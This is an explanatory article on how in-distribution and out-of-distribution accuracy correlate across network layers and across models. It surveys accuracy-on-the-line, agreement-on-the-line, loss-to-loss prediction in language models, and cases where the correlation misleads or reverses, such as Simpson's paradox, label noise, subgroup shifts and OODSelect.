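For each network and OOD dataset, Harun and colleagues take the ID and OOD accuracies of the probes on every layer, from the first to the penultimate, and calculate the correlation ρ between them. If both accuracies rise throughout the network, ρ is close to 1. In a network with a tunnel, OOD accuracy falls in the later layers while ID accuracy keeps rising or levels off, which lowers ρ, so a high value indicates a weak tunnel. Augmentation raised the average ρ from 0.77 to 0.86, and training on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 raised it from 0.54 to 0.88.

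Unlike the percentage retained, this measure uses ID accuracy and takes every layer into account. But Harun and colleagues point out that it doesn't show how much the tunnel reduces OOD accuracy. In a hypothetical ten-layer network, ID accuracy rises in steps of 10 points from 10% to 80%, then to 82% and 84% in the last two layers. OOD accuracy rises in steps of 5 points from 5% to 40%, then drops to 30% and 20%. The last two layers halve OOD accuracy from its peak, but ρ is still 0.83 because the first eight layers, where both accuracies rise, contribute most of the sum.

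Something similar happens in the published results. These four networks all learned from 32 × 32 pixel images of 100 ImageNet classes, and the figures are averages over eight OOD datasets:

| Network | ρ across layers | OOD performance retained | OOD accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-T, augmentation | 0.98 | 95.9% | 32.6% |
| VGGm-11, augmentation | 0.93 | 86.9% | 44.1% |
| ResNet-18, no augmentation | 0.78 | 41.3% | 16.9% |
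| VGGm-17, augmentation | 0.69 | 66.0% | 36.0% |

ViT-T has the highest correlation but only the third-highest OOD accuracy. VGGm-17 has the lowest correlation, yet it retains more of its performance than ResNet-18 and is more than twice as accurate.

### Across models

The standard procedure for comparing models comes from Miller and colleagues:

1. Train many models on data from one distribution, varying the architecture, the training algorithm, the amount of data and so on.
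2. Test every model on two test sets, one ID and one OOD.
3. Plot each model as a point, with its ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and its OOD accuracy on the vertical one, after applying the probit transform to both.

They then fit a straight line and report R², the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. For such a line, R² equals ρ², so an R² of 0.881 corresponds to a ρ of 0.94.

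Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and ran more than 100,000 evaluations on them and their checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The models included modern image networks as well as much older methods such as logistic regression, random forests and nearest neighbours (which gives an image the label of the most similar training images). Some of their results:

| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | R² |
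| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a remake of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes in ImageNet pictures | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with added fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the remake by Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite photographs | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
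| iWildCam wildlife photographs, after pretraining on ImageNet | New camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam wildlife photographs only | New camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

A high correlation means that a model's ID accuracy closely predicts its OOD accuracy, whatever kind of model it is. Classical results only bound the difference between a model's ID and OOD accuracy by some measure of the distance between the distributions, so when that distance is large, two models with the same ID accuracy could have very different OOD accuracies. In most of these experiments, models with the same ID accuracy had nearly the same OOD accuracy, but there were exceptions, such as on the Camelyon17 tissue slides.

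Miller and colleagues found that several common training factors only moved models along the line. In three experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, they varied model size, regularisation (penalties that discourage overfitting) and the settings of the training algorithm; tested networks after every pass through the training data; and trained models on random subsets containing between 1% and 80% of the data. R² was 0.99 in each experiment. Longer training and more data of the same kind improved OOD accuracy, but by the amount expected from the improvement in ID accuracy. The same held for four other shifts, including fog and satellite photographs.

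The effect of pretraining on other data depended on the dataset. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 or satellite photographs, the models fell on the same line as those trained from scratch. On the wildlife photographs, pretrained models fell on a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest, though they didn't test it, that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints may help a model to cope with a camera trap at a new angle but does little for satellite photographs, which are all taken from above.

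If the line holds for the expected shift, choosing a model is easy, since the best one on the ID test set should also be the best, or nearly the best, on the new data. The line is also a baseline for judging methods claimed to improve robustness, and effective robustness measures how far a model lies above it.

These across-model correlations can't be compared with a correlation across layers. The across-model figures are usually R² on a probit scale, for frozen classifiers with unchanged labels, whereas Harun and colleagues report ρ on the ordinary scale, for probes trained on new labels. Converting the figures to the same statistic and scale wouldn't make them comparable, because they measure different things. Every network in a collection could have a severe tunnel, and so a low ρ across its layers, while their final accuracies formed a perfect line. Conversely, ID and OOD accuracy could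 rise together across the layers of each network but at a different rate in each, so that the final accuracies were scattered.

### What a correlation leaves out

Multiplying all the OOD accuracies by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change ρ. The table gives the accuracies of five invented models on an ID test set and under three shifts. Each model's accuracy under shift B is half its accuracy under shift A, and its accuracy under shift C is a tenth of its accuracy under shift A plus 16 points.

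| Model | ID accuracy | Shift A | Shift B | Shift C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 42% | 21% | 20.2% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% | 25% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 70% | 63% | 31.5% | 22.3% |
| 4 | 80% | 70% | 35% | 23.0% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% | 40% | 24.0% |
| ρ with ID accuracy | | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Slope of the fitted line | | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.096 |

Under shift A, the best model loses 10 points, and under shift B it loses 50. Shift C is bad in another way, because raising ID accuracy from 50% to 90% gains less than 4 points on the new data. All three shifts have the same correlation, so ρ says nothing about how accurate the models are, how much they lose, or how much a better ID score is worth. The slope and height of the line are needed for that. (The probit transform bends the scale, so on transformed axes halving the scores does change ρ a little, from 0.993 to 0.982.)

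The same thing happens with real data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fitted lines relating neural networks' ID and OOD accuracies on the probit scale. R² was 0.999 for both CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two remakes of the CIFAR-10 test set, but the lines differed. The CIFAR-10.1 line has a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216, and the CIFAR-10.2 line has a slope of 0.768 and an intercept of −0.287. For a network with 90% ID accuracy, they predict about 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and 76% on CIFAR-10.2, which are drops of 9 and 14 points.

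The correlation also depends on which models are included. Suppose OOD accuracies deviate from a line of slope 1 with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the models' ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, R² is 100 / (100 + 4), or 0.96. If they have a standard deviation of only 2 points, R² is 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.5, although the models lie just as close to the line. So a low R² among a few similar models is weak evidence against a linear relationship, and a high R² is easier to get by including some very bad models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) gives an example from language models. In one collection of models, scores on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, showed no trend as the models improved at predicting text. The trend was visible in a second collection that covered a wider range of models.

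### Pearson and rank correlation

Some papers instead report Spearman's rank correlation, which applies the Pearson formula to the models' ranks on each test set rather than their accuracies. The result is 1 whenever the models rank in the same order on both test sets, even if the points form a curve. If the five models above scored 10%, 11%, 13%, 20% and 80% on the new data, the rank correlation with ID accuracy would be 1 and Pearson's ρ would be 0.79.

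The logit and probit transforms preserve the order of accuracies, so they don't affect a rank correlation, and nobody has to choose between scales. But ranks discard the size of the differences between models. If the two best of the five models swap places on the OOD test set, the rank correlation falls from 1 to 0.9, whether their accuracies there differ by 0.1 points, which could easily be sampling error, or by 20 points.

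Rank correlation is enough to check whether models with higher ID accuracy also tend to have higher OOD accuracy. Predicting a model's OOD accuracy, or judging whether it is higher than expected, requires the fitted line, and R² on the transformed scale measures how well that line fits.

### Why the points might form a line

It isn't obvious why a random forest and a deep network should fall on the same line. Miller and colleagues describe a simplified mathematical setting in which something close to this must happen.

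There are two equally common classes, and each image is a list of d numbers, x. The images of one class are scattered around a centre μ and those of the other around −μ, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier has a list of weights θ, and decides between the classes by the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy depends only on how far the centres lie from its boundary, measured in standard deviations:

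probit(ID accuracy) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The shift multiplies the centre by α, moves it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. Putting the new centre, αμ + βΔ, and the new spread, γσ, into the same formula gives

probit(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second term measures how closely the random direction aligns with the classifier's weights. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand, so the term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Miller and colleagues ran a simulation with 100,000 dimensions, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. If σ is 1, the second term is typically about 0.002, too small to see on a plot. A classifier with 95% ID accuracy would then have about 87.5% OOD accuracy.

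The slope depends only on properties of the shift. The classifier affects the first term only through its ID accuracy, so it doesn't matter how its weights were obtained. The proof covers only linear classifiers, but in the simulation, nearest neighbours and another nonlinear method followed the same line.

The argument depends on the weights being independent of Δ. This is a reasonable assumption for a model trained only on ID data, which has no information about the direction of the shift. It can fail if the pretraining data contain information about the shift, or if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. The result also depends on the shape of the data's scatter. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, and adding equal noise in all directions changes that shape, so in theory the linear relationship no longer holds. Miller and colleagues tested this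 on CIFAR-10 and found an R² of 0.44 with equal noise and 0.93 with noise that had the same shape as the data.

Passing that test supports this simple theory, but the theory doesn't explain everything. It predicts that the line passes through 50% on both axes, while all the tight lines that Baek and colleagues fitted lie below that point. Those lines come from tasks with more than two classes, which the theory doesn't cover. It also can't predict whether a new shift between photographs will behave like fog or like noise. Baek and colleagues mention another explanation, by Mania and Sra, which assumes that a less accurate model rarely gets an image right when a more accurate one gets it wrong.

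### Agreement on the line

Fitting the line normally requires labelled OOD data, but Baek and colleagues found a way to avoid this for neural networks. They measure the agreement of two networks, which is the share of images to which both give the same label, so no correct labels are needed. When the accuracies lie on a line, the agreements of pairs of networks also lie on a line, with almost the same slope and intercept (for ImageNet-V2, the two slopes are 0.946 and 0.972). One can therefore fit the agreement line on unlabelled images and use it to estimate OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. Where the pattern held, the estimates were wrong by 2 points or less on average. With other kinds of model, such as random forests, the two lines don't coincide. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the method to large pretrained models after light fine-tuning.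 Copies of one pretrained model tend to agree too much on OOD data, and the method worked reliably only when each copy started fine-tuning with a different random last layer.

### Language models

Language models fine-tuned on tasks with right and wrong answers show a similar pattern to image classifiers. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* reports accuracy on the line in question answering and text classification, even among models pretrained on different text corpora.

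Much recent work skips fine-tuning and compares losses instead of accuracies. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. On a multiple-choice test, researchers can measure the loss on the text of the correct answer. This lets them detect improvement earlier than they could with accuracy, which may stay at chance for a long time while the probability of the correct answer rises.

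Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six datasets, some of ordinary web text and one entirely of computer code. For a single model tested on two kinds of text, which is the comparison closest to accuracy on the line, they found that the losses follow

L_test = K × (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_test

E_train is the lowest loss any model could reach on the training distribution, and E_test is the loss that an ideal model of that training distribution would have on the test data. K and κ are fitted parameters. The relation is a straight line when κ is 1 and a curve otherwise. Subtracting E_train and E_test from the corresponding losses and taking logarithms straightens the curve, much as the probit transform straightens the trend in accuracies. The fitted curves predicted the losses of larger models trained with 20 times as much computation.

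κ was often close to 1 between sets of web text. It was higher from web text to code, so further improvement on web text brought less and less improvement on code. It was below 1 for many question-answering tests, where later improvements in training loss brought more improvement on the test than early ones did.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one architecture and one training recipe. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test which training factors move a model to a different curve. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) made little difference, and neither did changing the architecture, even between Llama and Mamba, which process text in very different ways. The model's size, the length of text it reads at once and the optimiser settings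 had almost no effect.

Their point-by-point comparisons show how large the effect of data can be. The losses below are averages over five sets of ordinary text and five question-answering tests, for models with about 420 million parameters:

| Model | Pretraining data | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
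| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational web pages, and C4 is a more general collection. All four models predict ordinary text about equally well, but those trained on FineWeb-Edu have a much lower loss on the tests. For Mamba, about two thirds of the difference comes from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but the C4 model has the lower loss on two tests of everyday common sense.

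These results fit those for images. More data of the same kind moves a model along the line, and data of a different kind can move it to a different line. But "ID" is harder to define here. Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that they have no matched pair of ID and OOD test sets, so they compare general text with test questions, and plot all models against the loss on FineWeb-Edu, including those trained on other data.

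The choice of text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on another collection, RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. At equal loss on C4 text, the RedPajama models did better on CoQA. At equal loss on a collection of computer code, the C4 models did better. They also found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as training loss fell on only 18 (39%) of 46 tests from an earlier study. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse, or showed no clear trend. This is consistent with the smooth curves above, because most of the 46 tests score the model's answers instead of measuring its loss on the correct one. Mamba never rose above chance on one of the tests that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used, yet its loss on that test followed the same curve as other models'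 losses.

Researchers now use the relation as a working assumption. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) assume that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if the pretraining data stay fixed. They can therefore compare language model designs by loss alone, using models small enough to train with little compute. They expect comparing datasets to require other techniques.

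For a given ID accuracy, doing well on one OOD test set doesn't seem to guarantee doing well on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested checkpoints from each run on seven OOD test sets. For each test set, they fitted a curve predicting OOD accuracy from ID accuracy and measured how far each checkpoint fell above or below it. They then calculated Pearson's ρ between these residuals for every pair of test sets. A pair could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, with no consistent pattern by model size or training data. The largest OPT model, fine-tuned on the SNLI dataset, had a final score of 86.0% on one OOD test set and 49.7% on another, where chance was 50%.

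## When a high correlation misleads

A correlation between ID and OOD accuracy describes a set of trained models, but researchers often treat it as advice to improve OOD accuracy by improving ID accuracy. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) recommend this outright in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. Miller and colleagues, who had also found linear trends, wrote more cautiously that it was unclear whether raising ID accuracy is the only or even the best way to raise OOD accuracy.

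The models on one plot usually differ in several ways at once, and changing just one of these may not move a model along the overall trend. Suppose a team trains a small network and a large one, and tests each after one, two and three passes through the training data. The numbers are invented:

| Network | Passes | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 1 | 80% | 60% |
| Small | 2 | 82% | 58% |
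| Small | 3 | 84% | 56% |
| Large | 1 | 90% | 75% |
| Large | 2 | 92% | 73% |
| Large | 3 | 94% | 71% |

Within each network ρ is −1, but across all six models it is 0.86, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Switching to the large network raises both accuracies, while training either network longer raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy. If the team picks the model with the highest ID accuracy, it gets 71% on the new data, whereas stopping earlier would have given 75%.

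Pooling can also hide a trend. Suppose two networks of the same size differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Both have ID accuracies of 92%, 94% and 96%, but the OOD accuracies are 80%, 78% and 76% for one and 60%, 58% and 56% for the other. Within each network ρ is again −1, but across all six models it is only −0.16, and the plot shows a vertical spread of points with no clear trend.

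### Shifts without a line

Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides, is the best-known exception to accuracy on the line. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from chance to 95% at a new hospital, which stained and imaged its slides differently. Miller and colleagues investigated why this affected some models so much more than others. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation, so randomness between runs wasn't the only cause. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the correlation. Strong augmentation narrowed the spread considerably but didn't eliminate it.

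They also considered how similar the test images are. Many patches come from the same slide or hospital, so a model that gets one wrong will probably get its neighbours wrong too, and a large test set may behave like a much smaller one. To imitate this, they built CIFAR-10 datasets out of many altered copies of a few pictures. OOD accuracy varied far more when they did this to the test set than to the training set. Part of the scatter on Camelyon17 may therefore come from having too few independent test images, though this experiment doesn't show how much.

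Wenzel and colleagues examined many more shifts. They took nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, and tested them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets with matching labels. They found four typical patterns:

| Pattern | Example: training data, then OOD data | OOD accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rising line | Clip art, then sketches (DomainNet) | Rises with ID accuracy |
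| Vertical line | Sketches, then photographs (PACS) | Varies widely among models with similar ID accuracy |
| Horizontal line | Infographics, then quick drawings (DomainNet) | Low for every model |
| No clear trend | Wildlife at one camera trap, then another (Terra Incognita) | Hardly related to ID accuracy |

Wenzel and colleagues found that the order of the models seemed largely random from one dataset pair to the next. This suggests that a vertical line doesn't only mean the ID test was too easy to separate good models from bad ones. If it did, the same models should come out best on every OOD dataset.

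They never saw a falling line, and concluded that maximising ID accuracy is still a good strategy. This is reasonable for somebody who knows nothing about the coming shift, because higher ID accuracy helps if the line rises and does no harm under the other three patterns. But their averages make the relationship look more dependable than it is. Across the nine architectures, the mean ID and OOD errors they publish have a correlation of 0.95, even though only some of the dataset pairs showed a rising line. They also found that accuracy on *other* OOD datasets for the same task was a better guide than ID accuracy.

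### Which models are on the plot

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found cases on Camelyon17 where OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. They started with ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten new seeds and between one and ten passes over the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every original network, the retrained models with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy.

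The ID accuracies covered such a narrow range that this pattern was hard to see. To widen it, Teney and colleagues trained another 24,000 last layers in batches of 24, with a penalty for resembling the others in the batch. The quantity they minimised was

total loss = classification loss + λ × diversity loss

The diversity loss compares every pair of classifiers in the batch on every training image. It multiplies their gradients, which list how strongly each feature affects a classifier's top score. The product is large when both classifiers depend on the same features in the same way, so penalising it trains them to use different features. The resulting models covered a much wider range of accuracies, and the falling trend became obvious. In some copies, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy, then fell as ID accuracy improved further.

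Teney and colleagues then plotted their data in the usual way, keeping only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and putting all ten copies on one plot. The falling trends disappeared, leaving a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Fixing the number of passes had removed the variation that produced the trends, while the copies still differed in their overall level of OOD accuracy, as in the second invented example.

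They found inverse relations on four of five further datasets. One consists of research paper abstracts, which a small language model had to sort into 172 categories after training on papers from a different period. A trade-off is easier to find on another, Waterbirds. Most birds in its training pictures appear against a matching background, and the OOD score is the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. This design almost guarantees that a model that learns to use the background will gain ID accuracy and lose OOD accuracy.

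This matters most when researchers choose models. Many studies keep only the version of each model with the highest ID accuracy before comparing OOD results, which discards any model that trades some ID accuracy for better OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues give the example of a benchmark whose creators reported no correlation between ID and OOD performance. The creators had tuned every method to between 98% and 99% ID accuracy, a range so narrow that a correlation would have been very hard to detect.

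An ID score near the maximum can't help in choosing between models. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) tests DistilBERT, a small transformer language model, on a widely used collection of real and fake news. It reports F1, which combines the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. When the test articles covered topics absent from training, F1 averaged above 0.999 over five seeds on held-out articles like those in training, but 0.26 on the test articles. Some of this drop came from a badly placed decision threshold, since choosing the best threshold with the test labels raised the test average to 0.80. But even on average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold, the transformer scored 0.86 on the new topics, while a simpler linear model scored 0.95.

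The evidence from Camelyon17 has limits too. Most of it comes from last layers trained on frozen features, and Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how often inverse relations occur. The trade-off can also be avoided on this dataset, since methods that build in more knowledge of the task have beaten both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in their experiments. The results do refute the claim that ID accuracy is always a safe criterion for selecting models, but a better criterion usually requires some labelled OOD data, and without it one can't tell which earlier checkpoint to keep.

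### Noisy labels

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that errors in the training labels can turn a positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy into a negative one. In their first experiment, networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. The researchers gave some training images the wrong label and coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label. They trained each network until it made no errors on the training set, which meant it also memorised the wrong labels. The OOD test images had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when there was little label noise, but moved in opposite directions when there was more.

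The second experiment used satellite photographs in which the region partly predicted the label, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 models and found three results:

- Models that fully memorised the noisy labels had an inverse relation between ID and OOD accuracy.
- Models that fully memorised clean labels had a positive one.
- Models that saw the noisy labels without fully memorising them, because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or a smaller network, had a positive but weaker one.

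Their explanation is based on features that are irrelevant to the task. To memorise a wrongly labelled image, a classifier has to use whatever distinguishes that image from similar ones, so it may end up with small weights on many irrelevant features. These weights do little damage on ID data. But suppose a linear classifier gives a weight of 0.02 to each of 1,000 irrelevant features, and a shift moves each of them by 0.1 in the unfavourable direction. The score then changes by 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2, which flips any decision whose margin was smaller than 2.

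Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers. Let m be the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, with weights of size between τ and M. The shift moves these features independently, with spread σ, and its weighted average movement against the classifier is at least γ. If C is the highest score of any image labelled positive, and C is at most mτγ, then the shift flips each positive label with a probability of at least

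1 − exp(−m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²))

With everything else fixed, this approaches 1 as m grows. More training data doesn't necessarily help, because if the rate of label noise stays constant, a larger dataset also contains more wrong labels to memorise. In their simulations of linear classifiers, larger noisy datasets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

The reversal requires several conditions at once. In the two image experiments, it occurred only with both label noise and a misleading feature, such as colour or region. With the misleading feature alone, the correlation stayed positive. The satellite experiment also had a very high level of noise. Still, early stopping alone restored a positive trend there, so it is worth checking whether models have memorised their training labels before relying on their ID scores.

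### Subgroups and sources

Sometimes the OOD data contain the same kinds of example as the training data in different proportions. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of six datasets made up of a majority group and a minority group. A typical case is a set of cat and dog pictures in which most of the cats are indoors and most of the dogs outdoors, so that outdoor cats and indoor dogs form the minority. The two groups made up 90% and 10% of the ID data but half each of the OOD data, so

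ID accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy

OOD accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy

Suppose the majority group makes up 90% of the ID data and 50% of the OOD data, and a change in training raises majority accuracy by a points and lowers minority accuracy by b points. ID accuracy changes by 0.9a − 0.1b and OOD accuracy by 0.5a − 0.5b. If b is more than a but less than 9a, ID accuracy rises and OOD accuracy falls. For instance, if majority accuracy rises from 90% to 95% and minority accuracy falls from 50% to 40%, ID accuracy rises from 86% to 89.5% and OOD accuracy falls from 70% to 67.5%.

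The same formulas can produce a perfect correlation that means very little. If minority accuracy is 50% in every model and only majority accuracy varies, ID and OOD accuracy rise together and ρ is exactly 1, although no model is better than another on the minority examples, which are more common in the OOD data.

Liang and colleagues plotted their models' majority and minority accuracies against each other and found a curve they call a "moon shape". On the three datasets where the background or a similar cue was linked to the label, models along part of the curve had lower minority accuracy as their majority accuracy rose. A controlled experiment suggests that the link contributes to the curvature. They varied only how strongly the cue predicted the label, keeping the number of training images at 10,000 and the class and group sizes fixed, and the relation became more curved as the link grew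 stronger.

On the other three datasets, where the minority was merely rare, the probit transform straightened the curve, consistent with what Miller and colleagues had found. With a misleading cue, the relation stayed curved even after the transform. Baek and colleagues' method, which estimates OOD accuracy from how often pairs of models agree, also overestimated accuracy in these cases, probably because models that rely on the same cue make the same mistakes.

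A related problem arises when data come from several sources. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, study provenance shift, a change in how strongly the source of a text predicts its label. For example, one hospital might first supply notes from patients selected for suspected drug abuse and later supply notes from everybody. The toolkit measures the link by

log α = log₁₀(share of positive labels in source 1 / share of positive labels in source 0)

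The correlation between source and label is 0 when both sources have the same share of positives. Tan and colleagues trained at −0.6 and used +0.6 as the OOD test, with equally common sources and labels. In training, about 20% of examples from one source and 80% from the other were positive, and the test swapped these shares. A classifier that recognised only the source would be right about 80% of the time on the training mix and 20% of the time on the OOD test.

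Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group of examples a model handles worst. In datasets on drug abuse, hospital mortality and hate speech, ID worst-group accuracy didn't reliably predict OOD worst-group accuracy over five training runs per dataset. That finding is weak on its own, because runs with the same settings have similar ID scores, and a narrow range lowers any correlation. In the training curves, which are more informative, ID worst-group accuracy was high from early on, while OOD worst-group accuracy rose slowly or fell, and no checkpoint came close to closing the gap.

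The size of the shift predicted OOD worst-group accuracy much better than ID accuracy did, with R² values of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 on the three datasets. A hospital could use it to predict how much accuracy a given model will lose as the mix of notes changes, but it doesn't replace ID accuracy, because it doesn't help to choose between two models before testing both. The experiments covered only two sources, two labels and one direction of shift. Discarding training examples until the sources no longer predicted the label raised average OOD worst-group accuracy from 0.57 to 0.65, a larger gain than any of the more complicated methods achieved.

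### Subsets selected because the trend fails

Liang and colleagues knew in advance which group each picture belonged to. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, look for failing groups without such labels. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the ID data and measure their ID accuracy.
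2. Record which OOD examples each model gets right.
3. Search for a set of S examples on which OOD accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with ID accuracy.
4. Measure the correlation on those examples again, using models that played no part in the search.

There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so each example j gets an adjustable weight s_j between 0 and 1. The search then minimises

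ρ(ID accuracy, OOD accuracy weighted by s) + λ × (S − Σs_j)²

by small steps, in the same way as one trains a network. The second term keeps the total weight near S. The accuracies are on the probit scale.

Six of the seven OOD sets below contain images, and the seventh contains online comments. The table gives the size of the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

| OOD data | Examples | Largest subset | Share |
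| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, Camelyon17 hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, Camelyon17 hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the full set of chest X-rays the correlation was 0.86, but on the 55,000 selected ones it was −0.60.

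A search through so many examples could find a pattern by chance, but testing on new models guards against coincidences peculiar to the models used in the search. The result also held, though more weakly, when the two groups of models came from different families of architecture. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect wasn't simply picking the hardest ones. Searches for subsets of different sizes also tended to choose the same examples. These checks are good evidence that the subsets reflect something real about how this kind of model behaves.

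The shares in the table are easy to misread, however. Suppose that, in a set of 100 images, a 10-point improvement in ID accuracy raises a model's chance of being right by 40 points on 23 images, lowers it by 10 points on 20, and doesn't change it on the other 57. OOD accuracy rises by (23 × 40 − 20 × 10) / 100 = 7.2 points over all 100 images, but without the 23 that improved, it falls by 200 / 77 = 2.6 points. If the models follow this trend closely, ρ on those 77 images can be near −1, even though better models do worse on only 20 of them. A subset can therefore be large because the search has removed the images where ID accuracy helps most.

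Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data" (Jarvis, 2026, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*). Those percentages match the smallest and largest shares that the paper reports, but the correlations alone can't establish her claim. With a correlation of −0.3, ID accuracy accounts for only 9% of the variation between models, so the model with the best average need not be the worst on that subset.

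It is also unclear what the selected examples have in common. A label for various conditions of the lining of the lungs was modestly more common among the selected X-rays (68%) than in the full set (61%). On three datasets of ordinary pictures, Salaudeen and colleagues used language and vision models to describe what distinguished the selected images, and judged the descriptions inconsistent. They point out that a model may rely on patterns people can't see, so failing to describe a subset doesn't prove that it is arbitrary.

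Wenzel and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions from test sets built to make models fail, and the warning applies here. OODSelect can show that an overall correlation hides cases in which higher ID accuracy goes with worse results, but not how common such cases will be in a new hospital, because it chooses its subsets by searching for the lowest correlation, not by sampling the patients a hospital would receive. The subsets are most useful when they lead researchers to a group that can be defined independently of the search, such as patients with a particular condition. Researchers can then test models on that group in the ordinary way.

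### Two OOD scores with a shared cause

ID accuracy alone could produce the correlation across models that researchers sometimes cite as evidence that a model which does well on one OOD test set will do well on others. If better classifiers score higher on every test set, any two OOD scores will rise together, even if models that do better than their ID accuracy predicts on one test set are no more likely to do so on the other.

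Partial correlation removes this shared influence by correlating only the residuals, the part of each OOD score that a trend fitted to ID accuracy doesn't predict. With straight-line trends, the result follows directly from three ordinary correlations. If ρ₁₂ is the correlation between the two OOD scores, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are their correlations with ID accuracy,

partial correlation = (ρ₁₂ − ρ₁ρ₂) / √((1 − ρ₁²)(1 − ρ₂²))

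Suppose scores on two OOD test sets each have a correlation of 0.9 with ID accuracy. If their correlation with each other is 0.81, their partial correlation, controlling for ID accuracy, is 0. If their correlation with each other is instead 0.7, which still looks high, the partial correlation is (0.7 − 0.81) / 0.19 = −0.58. Models that do better on one test set than their ID accuracy predicts then tend to do worse than predicted on the other.

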